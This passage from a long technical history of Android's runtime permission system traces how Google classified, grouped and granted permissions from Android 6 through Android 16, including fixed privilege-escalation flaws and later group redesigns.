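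The permissions in the Phone group carried even more varied risks. READ_PHONE_STATE gives access to identifiers that can be used to track a device. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*, a survey by Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur of research from 2010 to 2022, describes this risk. CALL_PHONE lets an app make calls that can cost the user money, and READ_CALL_LOG reveals whom the user has spoken to. An app that obtained READ_PHONE_STATE could later obtain the other two without another prompt if its manifest listed them.

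The Contacts group combined access to the address book with GET_ACCOUNTS, a permission that can reveal the user's email address. An app that needed only the email address to fill in a registration form therefore asked for the same group as an app that read every contact.

In Android 6, Google put the camera and microphone in separate permission groups, so granting an app access to the camera did not grant it access to the microphone. The Play Store had shown both under one heading in 2014.

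Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that run-time permissions are fairly fine-grained to support auditing and enforcement, and are grouped to avoid too many prompts. An app that lists only READ_CALENDAR in its manifest cannot change events, even though the prompt covers the whole Calendar group. This limits the damage if an attacker takes over an honest developer's app, but does little to stop a developer who wants more access, because adding WRITE_CALENDAR to the manifest takes one line.

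### Deciding what deserved a prompt

Google had more reason to be selective about which permissions it classed as dangerous once each one could interrupt the user at run time, rather than just add a line to the list on the installation screen.

In *How to Ask for Permission* (2012), Felt, Egelman and colleagues had already proposed a decision tree for matching each permission with a way of granting it. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues report in *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) that, under this scheme, Android could grant most permissions automatically, but twelve, or 16%, needed a run-time dialog.

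Google's nine groups include only six of the twelve permissions on the researchers' list, among them those for location and for reading and sending SMS. Another four were on the preview's list of normal permissions: INTERNET, NFC, ACCESS_WIFI_STATE and WRITE_SYNC_SETTINGS. Google also put the camera, the microphone and contacts behind a prompt, though none of these were on the researchers' list.

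Google also changed some levels during the preview. In June 2015, Data Theorem's *Android M* (2015) pointed out that three sensitive permissions were classed as normal, so apps would receive them automatically. By the final release, READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE had moved to the Storage group and GET_ACCOUNTS to Contacts, and users had to grant WRITE_SETTINGS on a settings page. It is unclear whether the criticism influenced these changes.

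Google could also change what needed approval without changing a permission's level. Apps can estimate a phone's location from nearby Wi-Fi networks. Android 6 began to require a location permission before an app could get the hardware identifiers of nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, according to Android Developers. ACCESS_WIFI_STATE could stay at the normal level because the most revealing data now required another permission.

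### Why network access became normal

INTERNET had been a dangerous permission. In June 2014 Google moved network permissions off the Play Store's main permissions screen because most apps needed them. In 2015 it reclassified INTERNET as normal, a change that the tutorial site Tuts+ reported before Android 6 was released. Apps now received network access at installation without a prompt, and users could not revoke it.

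If Android had prompted for INTERNET, the prompt would have appeared in most apps. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 83% of apps in Google's store used the permission for full network access, more than any other permission. The prompt would have had the same weakness as the old installation warnings, which appeared for harmful and harmless apps alike.

Google's stated reasons, however, were about security. Kenton Varda, a developer of Sandstorm, a system for running web apps on a private server, described and answered two arguments that he attributed to the Android team. The first was that users could protect their data by denying apps access to it. For example, someone who did not want an app to upload contacts could deny it the contacts permission.

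Varda (2015) objected that people may want an app to use their contacts without sending them anywhere. A contact manager has to read the address book but may not need to share it with its developer. If the system can block an app's network access, people can give sensitive data even to an app they don't trust. When network access is automatic, any app allowed to read contacts can also upload them.

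The second argument was that blocking an app's network access would not stop leaks. An app can open a web page in the browser by using an intent, Android's mechanism for asking another app to do something. It could put private data in the page's address, and the browser would send that data to the developer's server.

Varda replied that this might be a flaw in intents and Android could ask the user before opening the link. EFF called the argument a "red herring", because blocking direct access would still stop many apps from leaking data even if some found another route. This seems right to me as far as it goes, because the user might notice a browser opening, whereas a direct connection can run unseen in the background.

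EFF's example was Moplus, a software library from the Chinese company Baidu that was in more than 14,000 apps. It let an attacker remotely send fake text messages or install other apps. EFF thought that many users would have avoided the risk by refusing network access to some of these apps. That is plausible for a flashlight app, but no one had tested how people would answer such a prompt.

Varda did not favour a simple prompt for INTERNET either, because he thought that asking at an app's first connection would annoy people without helping them much. He suggested combining the security decision with a choice that the user already had to make. For example, a mail app could request a mail account from Android. Android would show a form for the server's address and password, which the user had to enter anyway, and then let the app connect only to that server.

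This would make the permission more fine-grained without adding an interruption, but it works best for apps whose users know which server they want. Users of a game that fetches advertisements have no such choice to make. EFF suspected that Google's real motive was to protect advertising revenue, and Tom's Hardware made a similar guess. Varda thought the difficulty of designing a good interface was a more likely explanation. None of them had direct evidence of how Google had decided.

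### Special access for settings and overlays

Google considered a few permissions too risky for an ordinary prompt. According to Mayrhofer and colleagues, Android 6 moved SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW, WRITE_SETTINGS and CHANGE_NETWORK_STATE to a new special access category. SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW had been classified as dangerous, while the preview had listed the other two as normal. WRITE_SETTINGS therefore went from requiring no prompt to requiring a more demanding approval than reading text messages did.

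It is harder for users to approve a permission by reflex when they have to find a switch on a settings page. This matters for an app that can draw over others, because it could imitate another app's screen to capture a password. WRITE_SETTINGS affects the whole phone, so granting it by mistake can affect more than the app that requested it.

The stricter procedure did not apply to every app, because the pre23 flag on WRITE_SETTINGS lets Android grant the permission automatically to apps that target a version before Android 6. This avoided breaking older apps, but it left some of them with a powerful permission that newer apps had to ask for.

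### Are the five classes a scale of risk?

Mayrhofer and colleagues divide permissions into five classes "in increasing order of severity":

- **Audit-only** permissions have the level normal. They pose little risk and mainly serve to show what an app does.
- **Runtime** permissions have the level dangerous and protect commonly used sensitive data.
- **Special access** permissions expose more data or carry more risk, so the user has to grant them in the settings.
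- **Privileged** permissions are for preinstalled apps that the phone maker has put on an allowlist.
- **Signature** permissions guard internal or highly privileged actions.

The first three form a rough scale of risk, as estimated by Google. The user does nothing to approve the lowest, answers a prompt for the next, and has to find a switch for the highest. The last two depend on who made the app or put it on the phone, so a user cannot give an ordinary app from the store a permission that is only for software signed with the platform's key.

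The order makes more sense as a measure of how hard it is for an outside developer to obtain a permission. Permissions that are harder to obtain are often riskier, since Google has good reason to keep its most powerful functions for software it trusts. But a developer with two apps could define a signature permission just to let them share a colour scheme, and that permission would be in the highest class even though misusing it would do little harm.

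The 2015 changes also show that a permission can change class while its function stays the same. An app with INTERNET could still open network connections after the permission became normal. Google had changed its view of whether a prompt was worthwhile. That depends on the harm the permission could do, how common it is, and how well people can answer the prompt.

### How often would Android have to ask?

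Wijesekera and colleagues measured how often apps used permissions in daily life. They modified Android 4.1.1 to log every permission check and lent phones running it to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests. About 75% came when the user could see no sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off.

Most of these checks concerned harmless matters, such as whether the phone had a connection. The researchers therefore looked separately at the twelve permissions on the 2012 list. Some checks of these permissions revealed nothing sensitive, so they also counted how often an app actually obtained data or sent a message. These are the averages for one user in one day:

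| Data or action | All uses | Uses with a visible sign of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 4,639 | 758 |
| Reading text messages | 450 | 378 |
| Browser history | 14 | 12 |
| Sending text messages | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 5,111 | 1,155 |

The total is 213 an hour, or one every 17 seconds, day and night. The paper gives this as the rate of requests, but the figure matches only the uses in the table. Including checks that exposed no sensitive data, there were 11,598 requests a day, or about 483 an hour. Wijesekera and colleagues concluded that asking the user every time was infeasible at either rate.

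Whether it is practical to ask every time seems to depend on the permission. Location accounts for 91% of the uses in the table. A prompt for every text message sent would have appeared about eight times a day, which is tolerable, although the user had presumably just written many of those messages. Asking each time could be reasonable for a rare action with serious consequences, even if it would be impractical for location.

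At the end of the week, participants saw screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of the twelve permissions. They said they would have blocked 149 of 423 such uses (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. The most common reason was that the access seemed irrelevant to what the app did. For example, one participant could not see why an alarm clock needed their location.

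Participants gave these opinions afterwards, with time to think, and their answers could not stop an app from working. They also often misjudged what an app was doing, and correctly guessed the permission involved in only 24% of the requests they wanted to block. The 35% figure is therefore a better indication of discomfort than of how many prompts people would refuse. It also does not cover the camera or contacts, which were not among the twelve permissions.

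Participants wanted to block 43% of requests from apps in the background, against 29% from visible ones. The researchers built statistical models to predict these choices. When the screen was on, the best model used the person, the app and whether the app was visible. Adding the type of permission made this model slightly worse, after allowing for the extra complexity, but it improved predictions when the screen was off.

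This result points to a limitation of any scheme that classifies permissions without considering the app that requests them. People judge READ_SMS differently in a messaging app than in an alarm clock, but Android's levels and groups treat it the same way in both. However, all twelve permissions were already considered sensitive, so the result does not show that levels are useless for separating location access from permissions such as changing the wallpaper.

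It also raises a problem with asking only at first use, as Android 6 did for each group. Wijesekera and colleagues had criticized the same approach on Apple's iOS. Someone might let an app check their location while looking at a map, then be surprised that the app kept checking with the screen off. Android 6 applied the user's first answer to both situations.

Asking only about uses that people would want to block would not solve this alone, because the researchers' models, applied to the logs, predicted about 1,790 such uses per person per day. A system would also have to remember each answer and recognize similar situations. A follow-up study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), proposed a machine-learning model to do this. If a user had accepted an app's access in certain circumstances, the system would not prompt while those circumstances lasted and would treat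 the request differently once they changed.

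## Android 8 in 2017: granting single permissions within a group

On Android 6 and 7, if a user granted a messaging app's request for SEND_SMS, Android also gave the app every other permission in the SMS group that its manifest listed, such as RECEIVE_SMS, even if the app had not requested it. Since Android 8, released in August 2017, apps that target API level 26 or higher receive only the permissions they request. Once the user has approved one permission in a group, though, Android grants later requests from that group without a prompt.

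### The rule before and after

Google announced the change in Android Developers, where it wrote that the system had "incorrectly" granted the rest of the group. In the pseudocode below, P is the permission that the app requests. The old rule worked roughly like this:

```
request(P):
    if the manifest does not list P: refuse
    if the app holds no permission in P's group:
        ask the user about the group
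        if the user says no: refuse
    grant every permission in P's group that the manifest lists
```

This is the new rule:

```
request(P):
    if the manifest does not list P: refuse
    if the app holds no permission in P's group:
        ask the user about the group
        if the user says no: refuse
    grant P
```

Only the last line differs. Both versions leave out some special cases, such as a user who has chosen "Don't ask again" or an employer that controls the phone's settings.

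Under both rules, Android skips the question if the app already holds a permission from the group. This is the automatic group grant.

Google's example is an app whose manifest lists READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE and WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, the two permissions in the Storage group. The app first requests permission to read, and the user allows it.

| Event | Target API level 25 or lower | Target API level 26 or higher |
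|---|---|---|
| The app requests READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | Android shows a prompt | Android shows a prompt |
| The user chooses "allow" | The app gets READ and WRITE | The app gets READ |
| The app later requests WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | The app already holds it | The app gets WRITE without a prompt |
| Prompts in total | 1 | 1 |

The two apps end up with the same permissions after the same single prompt. They differ between the second and third events, when the newer app can read shared files but not change them. The newer app gets WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE only if it requests it.

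As with the Android 6 prompts, developers could delay the change by keeping a lower target level. The old rule still applied on Android 7 phones, even to apps built for Android 8, so a developer who tested only on an older phone could fail to notice that the app hadn't requested a permission it needed.

Neither rule lets an app obtain a permission that its manifest does not list. Google checks this limit with a test described in the Android Open Source Project's *Add CTS test for verifying runtime permission grant scope*. The test is part of the Compatibility Test Suite (CTS), which phone makers run to show that their version of Android behaves as it should. It grants an app the only permission the app lists from a group, then verifies that the app has not received the group's other permissions.

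### An earlier fix in August 2015

Google had tried to make the same change two years earlier, shortly before it released Android 6. In *Grant only requested permissions not the whole group*, Ganov described granting only the requested permissions as the existing policy and called granting the whole group a "regression", meaning a fault that breaks something that used to work. He also described it as policy that if an app already had a permission in a group, Android should automatically grant its next request from that group. His August 2015 version therefore contained both parts of the rule that Google published in 2017.

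To decide whether a user had approved a group, an Android function checked the group's permissions one by one and returned "true" as soon as it found one that the app held. Ganov added an optional filter to this function so that Android could check either the whole group or only the permissions in the current request. If the app held a permission in the group but none of those it was requesting, Android granted the requested ones without showing a dialog.

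Ganov added the same filter to the functions that grant and revoke permissions. When a user chose "allow" in the dialog, or an employer's policy approved every request automatically, Android then granted only the requested permissions. The switches on Android's settings pages still worked on whole groups, because the code for those pages called the same functions without a filter. In his version, someone who turned on an app's storage switch there would have granted both reading and writing.

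Pedowitz (2015) removed the fix on 21 August 2015 in *Revert "Grant only requested permissions not the whole group"*. His message cites two bug reports by number but gives no reason, so it does not show whether the fix had broken apps, caused trouble elsewhere in Android or come too late. Android 6 came out that October with whole-group granting still in place.

By February 2017, developers of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome, were preparing for the narrower rule. Ted C, in *[Android] Explicitly request all needed runtime permissions*, told a colleague that Android had granted permissions by group since Android 6 and that this "no longer holds going forward". Google had therefore decided to bring the rule back at least six months before Android 8 came out. It is unclear when the code returned to Android, or whether Google reused Ganov's version.

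Google regarded whole-group granting as a mistake both times, but Android worked that way for two years. A developer could easily have thought it was the intended rule, especially because the prompt named a group.

### What changed for honest, careless and malicious apps

Suppose an honest developer makes a photo viewer that lists both storage permissions. Most people only look at their pictures, and the app needs to write to shared storage only when someone saves an edited one. Under the old rule, the app could change or delete shared files as soon as the user let it read them. Under the new rule, the developer can wait to request WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE until the user first saves an edit, and the user still sees only one prompt. Before that request, a programming error in the viewer cannot damage the user's files.

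The benefit is greater if the developer carelessly listed a permission the app never uses. Barrera and colleagues had found misspelled and duplicated permissions in manifests, so some developers plausibly left unneeded ones there too. Under the old rule, the app received such a permission as soon as the user approved another one in its group. Under the new rule, the app doesn't receive it unless some part of the app requests it. The new rule also causes a failure when an app uses a permission without requesting it, because approval of another permission in the group no longer grants it.

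If an attacker exploits a flaw in an honest app, the outcome depends on how much control the flaw gives. Some flaws only let an attacker misdirect what the app already does, for example by supplying a file name that makes it overwrite the wrong file. If the app holds only READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, that write fails. But an attacker who can run code inside the app can request WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, which Android then grants automatically.

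This attacker cannot use the automatic grant directly from code confined to a service, the part of an app that works in the background. Only an activity, the part that provides a screen, can request permissions, according to the Android Open Source Project's notes for phone makers. Google made this rule to keep prompts from appearing out of context. An attacker with full control of the app could probably open one of its activities and make the request there.

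The change does very little against a developer who is malicious from the start. A photo viewer designed to tamper with files can request permission to read, wait for the user's approval, and request permission to write a second later. It can also request both at once, since the user sees one prompt for the group either way. If the first version's manifest lists only READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, an update can add WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, much as apps could add permissions through the Play Store in 2014. The developer needs one more request in the code than before, which might help someone examining the app spot the developer's intentions slightly more easily.

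### What an app holds and what the user has permitted

These cases suggest that the change narrows what an app holds at a given moment but not what the user's answer permits. The claim is easier to check if the two are written as sets. Once the user has approved a group, and as long as the approval stands:

- held under the old rule = permissions in the group that the manifest lists
- held under the new rule = permissions in the group that the manifest lists *and* the app has requested
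- obtainable without another prompt, under both rules = permissions in the group that the manifest lists

An app might list in its manifest all seven permissions that the Phone group had in Android 6, but request only READ_PHONE_STATE. If the user approves, the app receives all seven permissions under the old rule, but only READ_PHONE_STATE under the new one. It can still get the other six by requesting them, and the user won't see another prompt.

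Whether the first half of the claim is true depends on the developer. An app that includes all seven permissions in its first request still holds all seven at once under the new rule. Android 8 allowed apps to hold only some of the permissions in a group, but did not require them to.

Once a user has approved one permission in a group, Android grants the others when the app requests them, with a few exceptions. In Android 10, *Merge changes from topic "GroupWithGrantedAndDeniedPerm" into qt-dev* (Moltmann) stopped Android from granting a requested permission if a policy, such as an employer's, had fixed its setting. An employer could therefore block one permission even if another in the same group was approved. Ordinary users had no comparable way to approve one permission and refuse the rest of the group. The automatic grant continued after Android 8. In November 2020, *Add test for partially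 granted group request* (Myren, 2020) added a test for what happens when an app that holds some of a group's permissions requests more of them.

An update can also add permissions to the manifest, so the set an app can obtain may grow after the user has answered. The user's approval is therefore best understood as covering the whole group for as long as the app keeps a permission from it, which matches the prompt, since it names only the group. The old rule had the merit of giving the app roughly what the user had been asked about. Under the new rule the app gets less at first, but the user can't tell, and the decision is no easier.

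Android 8 narrowed one permission in the Contacts group, GET_ACCOUNTS. According to Google's Android Developers site, holding this permission is no longer enough for an app that targets Android 8 to see the accounts on the phone. The app can see an account only if it owns the service that manages the account or the user grants it access, which the user can do by picking the account on a system screen that the app opens.

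Approving access to contacts could still grant GET_ACCOUNTS too, but that permission alone no longer let an app see the phone's accounts. Google left the group unchanged and instead had users choose separately which account to share with an app. Google made no similar change for the SMS group in Android 8.

### Developers who had relied on the old rule

Chromium had been requesting one permission in a group and using the others granted with it. Ted C's change made the browser request every permission it needed. He identified two groups, location and storage, where it had done this.

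Chromium had requested only ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION when a website wanted the user's location. Under the new rule, receiving that permission would no longer also give the browser ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION, which covers approximate location. Ted C warned that the browser would crash if it began to use functions that required ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION, so Chromium now requested both. The second permission revealed nothing more about the phone's position, but Android checked for it by name.

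He also requested only WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE for downloading a file and only READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE for opening a file stored on the phone. A colleague confirmed that Bluetooth should continue to request only the approximate location. The team had to work out which permission each feature used, a step they could skip under the old rule.

Requesting several permissions also returned several results. A reviewer noticed that one part of Chromium checked only the first result before it updated the screen, and asked whether that still made sense. Ted C changed the code to check whether Android had granted all the permissions.

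He described requesting all the needed permissions and letting Android handle the granting as best practice. For a developer in a hurry, the simplest way to do this is to request everything in the group at the start. The app then works as before and keeps the same access. Chromium's code treats reading and downloading files separately, which shows that a careful team could do better, but the risk of a crash gives developers more reason to request too much than too little.

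The following year a developer ran into the storage problem with Titanium, a toolkit for building apps in JavaScript. Macias Garcia (2018), in *Android: Storage-permissions issue on Android 8*, tested four combinations of functions for checking and requesting storage permissions, and one of them failed:

1. The app checked whether it held WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE. It did not.
2. The app called Titanium's general function for requesting storage permissions. Android showed a prompt, and he chose "allow".
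3. Titanium reported that the request had succeeded.
4. The app checked for WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE again, and it still did not have it. A second request failed.

He filed this as a critical bug, but Titanium's developers closed the report the same day. One of them, Joshua Quick, explained that the function requested only READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE. Android had once been "lenient" and granted the other permission too, but Google had changed this for apps that target Android 8 or higher. Titanium 7.3.0 now set that target by default. An app could therefore lose a permission because its developer had updated the toolkit, even if the developer's own code hadn't changed.

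The failure could also be confusing. In Macias Garcia's case, the user had agreed to a prompt about storage and the toolkit had reported success, yet the app could not write to storage. The solution was to request WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE by name, which Android would then grant without another prompt.

These are only two cases, and the Titanium report concerned a test app, so they do not show how many apps broke or how serious the failures were. But they indicate that the change mainly made work for developers, while users had nothing new to learn.

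### Permissions that moved to another group

The automatic grant caused another problem because Android used the permissions an app held to determine which groups the user had approved. If a permission moved to another group, Android could treat that group as approved even though the user had never been asked about it.

An app that defines its own permissions can also place them in a group, and an update can change that group. Suppose a malicious developer has two apps, and the first defines a permission called USE_STICKERS:

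1. The first app places USE_STICKERS in the Camera group. The second app requests it, and the user approves access to the camera.
2. An update to the first app moves USE_STICKERS to the SMS group. The second app still holds it.
3. The second app, whose manifest lists READ_SMS, requests that permission.
4. Android finds that the app already holds a permission in the SMS group, so it grants READ_SMS without a prompt.

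The user has agreed to camera access and, in doing so, has also given the app access to their text messages. Android 8's change to granting single permissions does not prevent this, because the app specifically requests the text message permission.

Moltmann's *DO NOT MERGE (O) Revoke permision when group changed* fixed this for Android 8. After an update to an app that defines permissions, Android compares the old definitions with the new ones. If a dangerous permission now belongs to a different group, Android revokes it from every app that holds it, for every user of the phone. In the example, the second app loses USE_STICKERS at step 2, so at step 3 it holds nothing in the SMS group and the user sees a prompt.

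Android also revokes a permission that previously had no group but has joined one. It does not revoke a permission that leaves its group without joining another, since that permission can no longer help the app obtain others. Legitimate apps can lose a permission too, because Android revokes it even if the developer had a good reason for the move. An app that already has another permission from the new group can get the revoked one back without a prompt.

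Revoking a permission can require Android to shut down an app that is using it. Moltmann noted that doing this during the update could leave two parts of the system waiting for each other indefinitely. He therefore made Android copy the list of installed apps and carry out the revocations separately. An app installed in the meantime would be missing from the list, but it would not yet have the permission.

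Google added a matching test to the compatibility suite, described in the Android Open Source Project's *DO NOT MERGE (O) Test that changing groups prevents auto-granting*. It also applied the fix to Android 7, as recorded in the e Foundation's *[automerger] DO NOT MERGE (N) Revoke permision when group changed*. Later code in the e Foundation's archive also runs the check after other changes to a permission's definition.

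### Approvals meant to last only once

A similar flaw appeared after Google let users approve a permission for one occasion only. *Add one-time flag to permission if group is currently one-time*, a later change to Android's code, describes how the automatic grant could make these temporary approvals permanent. After a user gave an app one-time approval for permission A, the app could request permission B from the same group, and Android would grant B permanently without a prompt. When A expired, the app could request it again, and because the app still held B, Android would grant A permanently, also without a prompt.

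CVE (2023), a public register of security flaws, lists this as a way for an app to gain privileges without any action by the user. Google solved this by marking B as one-time if the app held A as a one-time permission, so that both would expire together.

The programmers also considered showing a prompt for B, but objected that it might change how existing apps behaved and that users would seem to be getting the same question twice, because both prompts would name the group. Naming permission B in the prompt could have avoided the apparent repetition, but Android would then have had to explain to users a distinction that its groups were designed to hide.

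## How Google redrew the groups, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Android 9 gave the call log its own prompt, separate from the Phone group's. Over the next eight years, Google made the scheme finer by splitting groups, splitting permissions, adding choices inside prompts and creating new groups. Some changes gave users a new decision. Others only made developers specify more exactly what they wanted, while one "allow" covered as much as before.

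| Version | Change | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Android 9 (2018) | Call-log permissions leave the Phone group | Call logs, separately from other phone functions |
| Android 10 (2019) | Background location and physical activity get their own permissions; Google hides the mapping of permissions to groups | Whether an app may learn the location all the time; whether it may detect walking, cycling and so on |
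| Android 11 (2020) | One-time approval for location, microphone and camera; background location moves to Settings | How long an approval lasts |
| Android 12 (2021) | Choice of approximate or precise location; new Nearby devices group | How exact the location is; access to nearby devices |
| Android 13 (2022) | Images, video and audio get separate permissions; Wi-Fi joins Nearby devices; notifications get a group | Photos and video separately from audio; notifications |
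| Android 14 (2023) | Access to selected photos and videos | Which items an app may see |
| Android 16 (2025) | Specific health permissions replace body sensors; trial of local network protection | Particular kinds of health data |
| Android 17 (2026) | Local network access joins Nearby devices | Nothing new, if the app already has a permission from that group |

### The call log leaves the Phone group

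Android 9 moved READ_CALL_LOG, WRITE_CALL_LOG and PROCESS_OUTGOING_CALLS into a new group for call logs. Android Police (2018) singled out PROCESS_OUTGOING_CALLS as worrying, because an app that obtained it through the Phone group could redirect a call to a number the user had not dialed.

Suppose an app that identifies callers lists READ_PHONE_STATE and READ_CALL_LOG in its manifest. On Android 8, once the user had approved READ_PHONE_STATE, the app could request READ_CALL_LOG and receive it without a prompt. Android 9 shows a separate prompt for READ_CALL_LOG. If the user refuses, the app can still detect that the phone is ringing, but Android leaves the caller's number blank, as Google explained in Android Developers.

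Google applied this change to every app on an Android 9 phone, whatever its target API level, so developers could not postpone it as they had the changes in Android 6 and 8.

A separate prompt helps only if people sometimes refuse it, as Android Police also pointed out. In October 2018, Google announced a control that didn't depend on users' choices, limiting which apps on Google Play could ask for call-log and SMS permissions (Android Developers Blog, 2018).

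After the move, the Phone group was no smaller than it had been in Android 6. While Google was developing Android 10, Moltmann's *Remove grouping for platform permissions* deleted a list of the groups from the system's manifest. That list still has seven permissions under Phone, because Google had added three since Android 6, for reading the phone's own numbers, answering calls and taking over a call from another app. READ_PHONE_STATE and CALL_PHONE were still together, so an app allowed to read the phone's status could also get the right to place calls that cost money.

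### Images, video and audio

READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE let a music player read the user's photos. For apps that target Android 13 or higher, Google replaced it with READ_MEDIA_IMAGES, READ_MEDIA_VIDEO and READ_MEDIA_AUDIO, as listed in Android Developers' *Behavior changes*. A music player can now request access to only audio files, and its prompt covers only those files.

The three permissions belong to two groups, one for images and video and one for audio. An app that requests images and video together therefore triggers a single dialog. A gallery app usually needs both, so a second dialog would add little, but a user cannot use the single dialog to share photos while withholding videos.

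Google had tried this split three years earlier. Moltmann's deleted list has separate groups for visual and audio media, with permissions to write as well as read, and a comment that they replace the storage permissions in Android 10. Google withdrew both groups and restored the Storage group between the second and third test versions in April 2019, according to Android Developers' *Class android.Manifest.permission_group* (2019), which doesn't include a reason.

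Splitting a permission doesn't change the prompt if both parts stay in the same group. Android 11 required apps that read the phone's own number to use READ_PHONE_NUMBERS instead of READ_PHONE_STATE. An app that needs only the number can now request narrower access, but the user sees the same prompt because both permissions are in the Phone group.

### Choices inside the prompt

Android 6 offered "allow" and "deny", with a "Don't ask again" option after a refusal. In Android 11, Google added "Only this time" to prompts for location, the microphone and the camera. A user can let a shop's app scan one barcode with the camera without giving it permanent access. Google also made a second refusal final, so that an app can't keep asking until the user gives in.

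Prompts have a different purpose in AICP's copy of Google's notes for system developers, parts of which date from 2020. The dialogs "are not meant to be user-choices, they are meant to be user-confirmations". On this view, a well-designed app asks only when the user already expects the request, and a refusal is mostly a sign that the app asked for too much or at the wrong moment.

Android 12's location prompt is hard to describe as a confirmation. The user first selects precise or approximate location and then how long the access should last:

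| Accuracy | Duration | What the app receives |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | While using the app | Both location permissions |
| Precise | Only this time | Both, temporarily |
| Approximate | While using the app | The coarse permission alone |
| Approximate | Only this time | The coarse permission alone, temporarily |
| Either | Deny | Nothing |

This dialog has five possible outcomes. When a weather app asks for the user's exact location, the user can choose to share only an approximate one. Previously the developer made that choice by deciding which permission to request, and early studies of manifests found that many apps requested both.

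Moving from approximate to precise location requires a second prompt. The app already holds ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION, and ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION is in the same group, so under the automatic group grant Android would grant it without asking the user. Instead, the app must request both permissions again, and Android shows a different dialog for the upgrade. On its Android Developers site, Google tells developers never to request ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION alone, because some releases of Android 12 ignore such a request. Ordinary users can therefore approve one location permission and refuse another in the same group, which Android 8 did not allow.

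Android 14 offered finer control than a single permission by letting users choose which photos or videos an app can see when it requests access. A new permission, READ_MEDIA_VISUAL_USER_SELECTED, lets the app reopen the selection later so that the user can change it. If the app has requested only videos, the selection screen shows only videos. XDA Developers reported that Android 14 could add this choice to the prompts of apps that target Android 13, whose developers had not prepared for it.

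A user who wants to post one picture can now give the app access to only that picture. Google could not have achieved this by dividing permissions further, because nobody could define in advance a permission that covers just the photos a particular person doesn't mind sharing.

### Location in the background

Android 10 introduced ACCESS_BACKGROUND_LOCATION, a permission for apps that access the phone's location while not in use. Wijesekera's participants had objected more often to access by background apps than by visible ones, but Android 6 had applied a user's answer to a permission request to both.

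The background location permission gives an app no location data by itself. It modifies the two foreground permissions, which determine how precise the position is. If the user has allowed only approximate location, the app gets only approximate location in the background too.

For a route-planning app with ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION but not the background permission, access works like this:

1. The user opens the map. Android sets the app's location access to "allowed", and the app receives positions.
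2. The user switches to another app. Android changes the setting to "ignored", and the location service stops sending positions.
3. The route planner doesn't crash, because this looks the same to it as a phone that cannot find any satellites.
4. The user returns to the map, and the positions resume.

An app also counts as being in the foreground if it runs a foreground service (a task that displays a notification while it works) declared for location. Turn-by-turn directions can therefore continue after the user switches to another app.

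The background location permission is in the Location group, but Android does not grant it automatically to an app that holds a foreground permission. On Android 10, the prompt included the option "Allow all the time". Google removed that option from the prompt in Android 11, and users now have to turn on background access on a settings page, according to Android Developers' *Request background location*. An app that targets Android 11 or higher is supposed to explain first why it needs the access and what the setting is called. Android can later send a notification reminding the user that the app has background access.

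A permission with the dangerous level now needs an approval procedure much like the one for appop permissions such as SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW. Google has made the approval harder to give without changing the level. A programmer who relied on the level alone would wrongly expect an ordinary prompt.

Google chose a simpler rule for the camera and microphone. Android 9 stopped background apps from using either one, with exceptions such as foreground services, and did not add a separate permission for background use.

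### Nearby devices

Since Android 6, an app had needed a location permission to identify nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. The prompt was misleading because an app that connected to headphones had to ask for the user's location.

Android 12 added the Nearby devices group, which covers Bluetooth and ultra-wideband (a short-range radio technology). Android 13 added the NEARBY_WIFI_DEVICES permission to the group, according to Android Developers' *Request permission to access nearby Wi-Fi devices*. The prompt now refers to connecting to devices, which is what the user of a headphone app is trying to do.

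The developer can also declare in the manifest that the app never derives location from Wi-Fi information. The app then usually doesn't need ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION, though some Wi-Fi functions still require it.

This new group made the classification finer by separating two purposes that had shared one approval, so a user can let an app use headphones without giving it the phone's location. But the group is still broad, because any combination of Bluetooth, ultra-wideband and Wi-Fi permissions produces a single dialog.

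### Why Google hid the mapping

An app that relied on the old grouping could fail when a permission moved to another group. For example, a developer might have treated approval of READ_PHONE_STATE as approval of READ_CALL_LOG, since both were in the Phone group. On Android 9, READ_CALL_LOG needed its own approval, and trying to read the call log without it caused an error.

Google responded in Android 10 by preventing apps from looking up how permissions were grouped. Moltmann wrote that the grouping "was never meant to be authorative" (his spelling), but that nobody had documented this, so developers had assumed it would not change. He also hoped removing the information would discourage developers from handling groups at all, because doing it correctly involved many special cases.

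The removal also caused many apps to crash when they found a permission without a group. A second change, Moltmann's *Give platform permissions a dummy group*, therefore put every permission in a meaningless group, which is why READ_CONTACTS still has the group UNDEFINED in the system's manifest.

The permission controller holds the actual mapping of permissions to groups. From Android 11, Google can update it separately from the rest of the system, according to the Android Open Source Project's *PermissionController*, so a phone's groups can change without a new version of Android. Chuang's *Use PermissionControllerManager to get permission groups* made Android's own Settings app fetch the list from the permission controller each time, because a saved copy could become outdated. According to AICP, some kinds of device and some regions may use a different scheme.

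In Android 12, Google partly reversed the decision by letting apps query the current grouping again. Qt's *Android 12*, which covers support for that release in a toolkit for writing apps, lists the new function as something to implement. The documentation Zhang added in *Link to getPlatformPermissionsForGroup() in PermissionInfo.group doc* still describes the grouping as subject to change. An app can now find out how its permissions are grouped on a particular phone, but it doesn't need to know this if it requests each permission by name and handles refusals, which it still has to do.

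### Heart rate and other health data

BODY_SENSORS was one of the original permissions of Android 6 and had its own group. Android 13 added a separate permission for reading the sensors in the background, and Android 16 began to replace both permissions.

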